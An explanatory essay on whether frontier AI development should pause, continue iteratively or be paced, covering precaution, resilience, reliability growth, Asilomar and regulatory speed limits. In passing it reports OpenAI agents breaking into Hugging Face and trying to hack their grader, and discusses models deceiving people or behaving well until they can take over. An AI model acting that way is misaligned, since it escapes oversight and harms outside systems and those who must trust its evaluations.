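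Irving and MIRI differ over how hard the problem is. TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* reports his view that alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want, is solvable, but that companies might build very powerful systems before they have solved it. In Reed's summary of a later interview, Irving allows that the companies' alignment plans could work, but worries that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. MIRI thinks solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers.

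They also differ on what would end a pause. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, and "at minimum" until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. Irving proposes a more limited step in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A single leading developer would stop its frontier training runs, decide for itself exactly what the pause covers, and move staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

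MIRI's halt would end when researchers knew enough, while Irving's company pause could end because rivals had not joined in. The company would then resume training without having shown that its next model was safe. Anyone who strictly holds that developers must first prove safety could hardly accept this, but Irving's plan is less demanding for a company that cannot control its competitors. It would also be hard for the company to know when to give up on the pause, because it would have little to go on except ambiguous evidence about how its rivals would respond, and Irving observes that companies seldom act on such evidence.

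Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticized campaigns that focus on getting companies to stop unilaterally. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, but thinks anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

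The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. Steel sets out the objection as a dilemma. Weak versions, like the one from Rio, mean only that people need not be certain of a threat before they act against it, which no reasonable person denies. Strong versions require precautions against any serious and plausible threat. But precautions can be dangerous too, so a strong version can forbid the measures it requires, and it can also forbid doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

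The objection applies to AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that enforcing a global pause would require powers that make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely, and counts such a tyranny as an existential risk. If Belrose is right, a rule against risking permanent catastrophe forbids the pause as well as the technology.

One reply is to ignore any threat below a fixed level of evidence, but this fails because the evidence for the precaution's own dangers may also exceed that level. Another is to judge a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. A surgeon following this rule would prescribe antibiotics to prevent an infection without considering that overuse breeds resistant bacteria. As Steel says, nobody has given a good reason for ignoring such side effects.

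Gardiner's four conditions avoid the contradiction because they apply only when the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. Very few real decisions meet these conditions. Sunstein's supporters can answer that everyone already agrees to take precautions against catastrophe when they require almost no sacrifice, and that the difficult cases are the ones with real trade-offs.

Steel's own reply deals with those cases better. He accepts a precaution only if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it, a requirement he calls consistency. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers the least costly, a rule he calls efficiency. He also rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse to keep putting off a decision while people compare the costs.

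Under a rule restricting any activity that could plausibly cause a permanent catastrophe, a global pause fails Steel's consistency test if it could plausibly lead to permanent tyranny. Supporters of the pause would then have to show that this danger is far-fetched, adopt a rule that demands stronger evidence, or design a pause that needs less power to enforce. A pause that one company imposes on itself passes the test much more easily, but it also prevents less.

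Sunstein's objection therefore defeats any rule that considers only the dangers of going ahead. A consistent case for waiting remains possible, since the objection does not show that the dangers on each side are equal. But supporters of waiting have to compare the risks of a pause with the risks of progress, a comparison the principle seemed to spare them. Steigleder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about climate change. They argue that real decisions lack Rawls's two clearly defined options, because nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free world energy system would look like, and the measures needed to build one may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

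### Does deep uncertainty favor going ahead?

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead. Nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels either, and he thought people were right, on balance, to go ahead with fire. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future people imagine for AI. He also warned that people who argue about such futures for long enough become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it could keep working.

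Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, replied that Cowen was moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Alexander then tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three:

- **Past experience suggests a low risk.** About a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species arose and wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Someone has to argue for one comparison over the other.
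- **Extinction is only one possibility among many.** If there are 100 possible outcomes, extinction might seem to have a 1% chance. But anyone could lower the figure by thinking of more harmless outcomes, and nothing makes the outcomes equally likely.
- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans. There was no good evidence that it didn't, either.

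Alexander is right that ignorance does not make AI safe. Cowen's examples are also limited to technologies that humanity survived. But Alexander is wrong to add that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If "AI will cause extinction" and "AI will cause permanent tyranny instead" each got 50%, the chance of a good outcome would be zero. He does not rely on this rule for AI, where he gives a considered estimate of 33%.

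Alexander cites a survey suggesting that the typical AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5–10%. Cowen's warning about vivid disasters is a reason to lower such estimates, though not to zero. Even if this one were ten times too high, the chance of everyone dying would still be at least 1 in 200.

The precautionary argument assumes that a mistaken pause would be easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because ignorance of the risks alone does not show that people should stop. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, accepts this assumption. She thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much, and that people would be unlikely to leave something so valuable undeveloped for an extremely long time. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues instead that a pause would drive away investment that might not return,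 and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

This disagreement also affects who should bear the burden of proof. Belrose puts it on supporters of a moratorium because governments do not pause most new technologies. But governments do require drug companies and aircraft manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they sell a product. Where a mistake could be fatal and irreversible, those industries are a better comparison than new technologies in general.

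### How much evidence would be enough?

Since no developer can rule out every unlisted danger, a workable standard for "shown safe" has to allow some risk and specify how much. The argument from inductive risk, which Steel discusses, helps here. It holds that how much evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *B* the benefit of going ahead now instead of in a year, and *r* the amount by which a year's wait would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile when

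*r* × *L* > *B*

If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing a year's benefits, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 10,000. Suppose a developer's safety argument has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and such a flaw would create a 10% chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 1,000. If a year of checking were sure to find and fix the flaw, the developer should wait. If checking had only a 1 in 20 chance of doing so, a year's wait would lower the risk by 1 in 20,000, and the developer should go ahead.

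On this calculation, the standard depends on what people would learn during the wait as well as on how dangerous the system is. The calculation also requires the possible loss to be finite. Anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad will find waiting worthwhile whenever it reduces the risk at all, and no realistic evidence would satisfy them.

MIRI's standard is a scientific consensus, which is at least something people could reach. But *The Problem* gives reasons to doubt that this standard would work. MIRI says too few experts can tell a sound alignment method from a fatal one, so a consensus might form around the wrong method. It also thinks testing weaker systems cannot settle whether a method is sound, because a system that cannot seize power may behave well only until it can. MIRI says researchers could in principle develop a theory that predicts how a system will behave once it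 has that power, but they could test it properly only by giving a superintelligence the chance to take over. A consensus would therefore have to rest on a theory that nobody had fully tested.

Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* disagreed about how much testing could achieve. One doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions developed on weaker systems would work on the first system able to take over, and thought two-thirds would not be enough anyway. A critic replied that a difference between testing and real use does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic would trust methods more if they had kept working as developers slowly scaled up to AI able to replace AI researchers.

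That kind of evidence comes from building more capable systems, which a full halt would prevent. Researchers could still study existing models and work on theory during a halt, but Irving's complaint about current evidence suggests that this might not be enough. A halt with no fixed end is easiest to defend if those methods can answer the questions that must be settled before development resumes. If they cannot, its supporters need another way to learn safely or a reason to give up superintelligence altogether.

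## The view that steady progress leaves time to respond

Some people accept that nobody can foresee every danger and conclude that development should continue. They argue that some dangers will be discovered only through use, so stopping use would also stop the discoveries that would make the technology safer. They would advance in steps small enough that people can tolerate the mistakes and correct them before the next step.

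### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change is itself dangerous. He had outlined the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the Three Mile Island accident.

In trial and error, people try something new, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wildavsky thought opponents of nuclear power wanted to replace this with "trial without error", which would forbid trying anything without a guarantee against harm. He thought this rule would stop all innovation, and that the steam engine would certainly have failed it.

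Wildavsky also thought the rule would make people less safe. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because engineers have seen the early ones fail. With fewer trials, engineers have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors stay uncorrected. He quoted the social scientist Herbert Simon, who granted that learning from experience is costly but thought trying to predict it through research is also costly, and often much less reliable.

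This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one against demanding evidence, because there are ways to keep early errors small. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before millions take it, and learn from the side effects. Asking a frontier AI company to do the equivalent would still allow trial and error, but would limit the size of the first trials.

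### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent harm, from resilience, the ability to absorb, correct and recover from harms that nobody predicted. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue that anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs much less foresight, but it needs plenty of general-purpose resources, such as knowledge, wealth, communications and capable organizations. For example, a hospital with spare beds and well-trained nurses can help after a train crash or during an epidemic of a new disease, while a stockpile of one antidote helps only against the poisons it treats.

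On this view, too much prevention can leave people less able to cope with surprises because it uses up money they could have spent on recovering. In his letter, Wildavsky added that costly precautions drive out small producers, leaving a few large organizations that all respond in the same way. Accidents may then become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to be catastrophic.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky support their case with the fall in American death rates, from about 1,620 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. They also cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

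These figures are good evidence that growing richer has made people safer on balance, but they don't show that resilience was the main reason. Typhoid killed 26.7 Americans per 100,000 a year at the start of the period and almost none by the end, largely because cities began to prevent infection by filtering and chlorinating their water. But the cities were acting on what they had learned from earlier epidemics, so the example fits a mixed policy in which people learn from harm and then prevent its return.

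Wildavsky wanted a mixture of prevention and resilience. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he considers resilience usually better. In his letter, he proposed guarding only against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. Relying on resilience for everything, he wrote, would overload people's ability to respond. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply, because he wanted a variety of sources in case one failed.

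### How use removes faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), the software engineers Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how much trial and error can improve a program's safety. Engineers soon find and remove faults that cause frequent failures. Other faults can stay hidden for a long time, but they cause few failures.

Suppose a hidden fault causes failures at an average rate of *r* per hour, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after *t* hours of use is *e*⁻ʳᵗ, where *e* is about 2.718. On average, the fault then adds this much to the program's failure rate:

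*r* × *e*⁻ʳᵗ

To find the worst case, we choose the *r* that makes this as large as possible. Its derivative with respect to *r* is (1 − *rt*) × *e*⁻ʳᵗ, which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. The worst fault is therefore one that strikes about once in the time the program has been running. Putting *r* = 1/*t* back into the formula gives 1/(*e* × *t*), the most that any single fault can add on average. For a program that has run for 10,000 hours, three different faults compare as follows:

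| How often the fault strikes | Chance it is still there | Average addition to failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.00000005 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 0.000037 |
| Once in 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 0.000001 |

If the program started with *N* faults, then after *t* hours of use they together cause at most *N*/(*e* × *t*) failures an hour. With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one every 272 hours. Ten times as much use lowers the limit to a tenth.

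Reaching very low failure rates this way takes an enormous amount of use. To bring the limit for 100 faults down to one failure in a billion hours, the program would have to run for about 37 billion hours. A million copies could do that in a little over four years if every failure led to a fix in all of them. Learning by doing has an advantage here because widespread use can reveal rare faults that a developer would never find alone.

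The result holds only if engineers have a reasonable estimate of the number of faults, and if someone notices each failure, survives it and fixes its cause at once. People must also keep using the program in much the same way, and fixes and new versions must not add faults.

Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If engineers must see a fault cause five failures before they can diagnose it, the limit is five times as high. If people start using the program differently, the failure rate can jump, because earlier use provides little evidence about the parts that nobody had used. A bad fix can add a new fault, though this matters less once the corrected program has run for a long time.

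Their data include examples of these problems. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most intervals between failures were longer than the theory's minimum average. The one that fell far short came from a fault that engineers had introduced while correcting another. In a telephone switching system, reliability was at times more than ten times the prediction, but it dropped after long use, apparently when the company installed switches at new sites where people used them differently.

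Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others. Millions of users can give a model more hours of use in a day than most programs get in years. But nobody can count the faults in a neural network, and retraining a model to correct one behavior may change others. Attackers look for uses that nobody has tried, and the count of hours starts again with each new model.

The calculation also puts a limit on how often a program fails but not on how much harm a failure does, and it assumes that people can still fix the program afterwards.

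### Why airliners became so reliable

Commercial aviation is the best example of the method working on a dangerous technology. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, who studies how engineers come to trust complex machines, asks how anyone can know that an airliner meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours.

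Downer argues that the knowledge comes mainly from experience with aircraft in service. Airlines have flown similar aircraft for a huge number of hours, and investigators have studied the crashes closely. Manufacturers have changed their designs slowly, so what people learned from one generation still applies to the next. The tests and calculations for a new airliner are credible largely because it resembles aircraft with a known record.

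Commercial aviation fits the conditions behind Bishop and Bloomfield's limit. A crash is hard to miss, investigators can usually establish its cause, and the industry keeps operating even after fatal crashes. Airlines also use their aircraft in much the same way from year to year. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for operators to accumulate a comparable record, and whose worst accidents are too damaging to serve as lessons.

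So aviation's history supports learning through use, but not rapid innovation. Manufacturers gave up many possible improvements to keep their designs familiar. An AI company relying on this precedent should expect to make small changes and leave enough time between them to study what went wrong.

### Learning from each model

OpenAI set out the case for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. The paper describes two ways artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people across most tasks, might arrive. In a "discontinuous world", AI jumps suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practice for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers learn to make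 the next one safe by studying the current one.

OpenAI now believes that AI progress is continuous. It expects that releasing models will show how people misuse them, give society time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits sooner. Lessons from one model can help with the next only if the two are similar enough and people have enough time between them to apply what they learned. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI says it may test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

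OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of the older, discontinuous thinking. It had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's account misrepresented the history. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He considered this an early case of iterative deployment and said that none of it depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

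Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's account made concerns look alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and left the company free to "just keep shipping" in the meantime. His objection is sound even if progress is perfectly continuous. The lack of serious harm after GPT-2's release does not show that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI did not know the outcome when it decided. Releasing a model in steps is a good way to learn because the developer can stop between steps. A developer who needs proof of danger before stopping loses most of that advantage.

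Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be so similar to the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual releases can still expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

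Nora Belrose, who warned that a global pause could lead to tyranny, also argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* for continuing to build, because alignment research depends on feedback loops in which researchers try a method on a real model, see where it fails and change it. Belrose thinks researchers achieved little when they had no capable models to study and reasoned about imagined ones. A sudden jump in capabilities would weaken this argument, because the feedback would come from models unlike the one researchers had to make safe. Irving worries that today's models are poor evidence about later ones, and this concern applies even without a jump.

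### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a version of this view that does not depend on AI models improving slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use those products. They think that methods could improve at any speed, but that the benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads slowly.

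Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to spread slowly, partly for safety reasons. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, partly because the data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. The two argue that failures like this make people cautious about relying on AI for important decisions. Self-driving cars likewise took more than two decades to improve through use, because developers could safely expand the driving only gradually.

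For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI system with badly chosen goals would cause a catastrophe. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone gave it power over important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be given that power. They accept that a system might behave well only until it had enough power, but they treat such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect and correct it.

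They recommend resilience as the main policy against catastrophic risks. Against phishing, for example, they would rely on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, because a model has no way to detect whether the persuasive email it is asked to write will be sent by a marketer or a thief. They also favor early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on how attackers use AI. These measures can help against dangers that no developer foresaw, since a filter that blocks a malicious website works whether a person or an AI wrote the email linking to it.

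Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments. They think such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave many products dependent on the same few models, so that one weakness could affect them all. Wildavsky made much the same argument about large organizations. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging developers to release models that anyone can download, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult after a model has been downloaded, because its developer cannot take back the copies.

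They also give social media as an example where learning from use worked badly. Researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause, and companies and regulators have been slow to act. When a self-driving car crashes, by contrast, people can usually tell which company's product failed. Regulators suspended the license of one company, Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful competitor Waymo. Learning from use works less well when harm is hard to trace, as it will be with some uses of AI.

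Their claim that the risks come mainly from use is the weakest part of their argument. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's models, which broke in before their release. The models needed only an internet connection and a vulnerable outside system. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better security at Hugging Face would have helped, which is true and supports their case for resilience. But the incident shows that slow adoption does not always limit how fast a new capability can cause harm.

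### Accepting some harm, but not catastrophe

Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as telling Politico in an October 2026 interview that some bad things would happen "as society figures out the resilience". Altman would not restrict AI enough to guarantee that there were no major hacks or scams, because he expects people to do far more good with it than harm. But he does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI.

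Altman's position is close to Wildavsky's advice to guard against the worst evils and cope with the others. It depends on people recovering from ordinary harms faster than new ones build up. One objection is that the people who suffer those harms may not be the ones who decide to accept them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said "a handful of tech oligarchs" should not make that decision for everyone else. Wildavsky also thought it mattered who would bear which risks, and a company's confidence in the total benefits does not address that concern.

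A policy of accepting small harms and preventing catastrophic ones also requires a developer to know which is which before they happen. That may be possible for a danger someone has described, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. But nobody knows how large the harm from an unforeseen risk will be until it begins. The policy therefore needs a general way to limit harm from surprises, such as restricting what a model can access, or people who notice a growing problem while it is still small.

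OpenAI has since gone further towards accepting limits on AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

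The statement changes what iterative deployment requires of a developer. In 2025, OpenAI stressed learning from one system how to make the next one safe. Under the new proposal, a developer that reached a threshold without adequate safeguards would have to wait, as supporters of precaution want, but could keep learning from its existing models. The proposal also drops the assumption that safety work will keep up with capabilities even if nothing limits them.

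Constantin points out that OpenAI's statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the statement amounts to saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a requirement to show safeguards could stop a company that had none. But the requirement may seldom stop anyone if companies can set the limits themselves and loosen them whenever they judge their own safeguards good enough.

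OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Companies could compare models this way more easily than by arguing about what counts as intelligence. But the score does not directly measure whether a model can break into a computer or hide its intentions.

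OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible limit, since developers cannot learn from behavior they cannot see. But they would have to recognize the threshold before crossing it, because a model that people can no longer monitor may show no sign that anything is wrong.

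## The view that the pace should be controlled

Advocates of pacing think the speed of development should depend on what people have learned about the dangers, rather than defaulting to a stop or to steady progress. They would go slowly while people know little and faster once the evidence is reassuring. American biologists tried something like this in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into the cells of another.

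### The Asilomar rules

Scientists first reported joining DNA from different organisms in 1972, and some soon worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and do harm. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. They wanted precautions to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

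The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of this research, issued rules in 1976. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the rules banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. The lowest level matched an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

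In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli* K-12, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH loosened the rules in December 1978 and exempted the least worrying experiments. It also added a procedure for changing the rules, which it used about every three months. A change in January 1980 lowered the containment required for some experiments with K-12, the bacterium used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had used the technique and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

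The rules stayed easy to change partly because they never became law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, worried about inflexible laws based on fear instead of evidence. He preferred guidelines, which scientists would follow out of professional duty and to keep their NIH funding. But private companies could ignore them.

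Asilomar is good evidence that people can relax strict rules once they know more. It is weaker evidence that they would tighten them soon enough, because nearly all the findings about recombinant DNA were reassuring. The biologists were also lucky that a single finding about one strain applied to most of their experiments, whereas AI developers have to study a new system each time they train a model.

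The Asilomar participants may also have paid too little attention to deliberate misuse. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have helped them understand that threat but was not at the meeting. Knowing that a laboratory bacterium is harmless if it escapes does little to help people judge what someone might build on purpose.

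### When a small start pays

An example shows when it is better to start small. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. In each of two periods, using it at full scale brings a benefit of 10 if it is good and a loss of 200 if it is bad. People withdraw it as soon as they know it is bad.

Going to full scale at once gives an average result of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200, or −11, in the first period. By the second period everyone knows the truth. A good technology then brings 10 and a bad one is gone, which is worth 9 on average, so the total is −2. The same method gives these results for other plans:

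| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | −11 | 9 | −2 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale, then decide | −1.1 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Wait, and time reveals the answer | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and time reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial at one-tenth scale that can cause the full loss | −19.1 | 9 | −10.1 |

Using the technology at full scale from the start does badly because the whole loss occurs before anyone can react. The ordinary trial does better because it causes only a tenth of the harm and teaches people just as much. Waiting is better still if people can learn whether the technology is harmful without using it. If they can't, they know no more in the second period than in the first, so they continue not to use it and gain nothing.

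In the last row, a bad technology does all its damage no matter how little people use it. The trial then loses 19.1 on average in the first period. The information gained is not worth that loss, so either a ban or waiting would be better.

A trial can also reveal too little. If people go to full scale whenever a trial gives no warning, the trial is better than a ban only if it detects a bad technology more than about 60% of the time. In Gans's model, the chance of a warning equals the share of full adoption, so a trial at one-tenth of full scale would detect a bad technology only 10% of the time and would not be worth running.

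AI has hazards of both kinds. If a model gives bad medical advice, releasing it to a thousand people does far less damage than releasing it to a billion. But a small release is almost no protection against a model that can break out of its developer's computers and copy itself, because that model might do as much damage from one internal test as from a worldwide release.

### The value of keeping a choice open

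Waiting can be worth 9 in the example because people can decide after they have learned the answer. If they had to make a permanent decision at the start, their best choice would be a ban, worth 0. Economists call the difference option value.

In a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic account of why it can be better to delay an irreversible step. Wild land can still be developed later, but developed land may never recover, so developing it now gives up the chance to decide with better information. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss counts against developing now, even for a planner who does not mind taking risks. It is a reason to delay only if useful information is likely to arrive in the meantime.

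Later economists asked where information about a new technology comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it comes only with time, and in Gans's, only from use. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both and ask what rule a regulator should set.

### What a speed limit can guarantee

The company in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is more willing to take risks than society is, because it ignores some of the harm it may do to others or keeps a disproportionate share of the gains. It may also know more about the technology than the regulator does. In each period, the company chooses a scale, which can mean how far to develop the technology or how widely to deploy it, and it can never return to a smaller scale.

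The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows, and forbids the company to go any faster. The company pays no tax or penalty at any speed under the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, because the regulator adjusts it as use or time brings new information. The regulator might allow a large increase in the next period after good results and none after bad ones.

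Their first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better result in the worst case. The worst case for the regulator is a company that knows nothing more than the regulator does. Society then does as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, and no rule could do better with the same information. A company that does know more may choose to stay below the limit. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to make it hold back would also give society good reason to want it to hold back.

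Some other rules offer the same guarantee, but the second theorem shows that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to keep. If the regulator set the same limit but also charged the company a fee for staying well below it, the fee would push the company to expand even after discovering a problem. The regulator would then do better to drop the fee. A company that expects the regulator to change a rule may also alter its behavior to influence the new one.

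The "worst case" in these theorems covers only what the company might know and want. In the model, the technology is either good or bad, and the regulator starts with a probability for each and knows how much society would gain or lose at every scale. An unforeseen risk has no known probability or size, so the model does not cover it. A regulator could count unlisted dangers as part of the bad case, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their "other" row, but it would have to guess their probability and size.

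The right limit can depend heavily on that guess. If the possible loss in the two-period example were 20 instead of 200, going to full scale at once would be worth 16 and the small trial only 9.7. A regulator who believed the smaller number would set no limit. The theorems therefore support speed limits as a way to control a company that takes too many risks, but they do not show how fast it is safe to go when nobody knows what the risks are.

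Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where people use the extra time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. They assume that harms are at least as hard to fix at a larger scale. Under that assumption, a speed limit is still the best rule, and waiting has a second benefit because it allows time for this safety work.

They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. More powerful systems had caused no significant harm by the time they wrote, and people had learned a great deal from building them. But they dated that version of their paper June 2, 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

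### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers must slow down now, though he agrees that doing so made little sense in 2023. Extra time would have been of little use then, he says, because studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way. Today's models can do both, and researchers can learn from them how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

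In terms of the two-period example, he thinks waiting would have revealed almost nothing in 2023 but would reveal a lot now. This is a good reason for alignment researchers to prefer a slowdown today. But governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires a model capable of deception. Amodei himself counts more time for public debate among the benefits of pacing. His comparison with bacteria may also apply to the present. If superintelligent systems differ from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023, studying today's models may not help much either. Irving has a similar worry about current evidence.

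Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that is no better aligned could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

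This forecast is Amodei's own, and the public evidence of faster progress was mixed at first. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, report that Anthropic's figures suggested a steeper trend, while an independent measure by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Developers may notice an acceleration before outsiders do, because they seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. This also makes it hard for outsiders to check what developers say about it.

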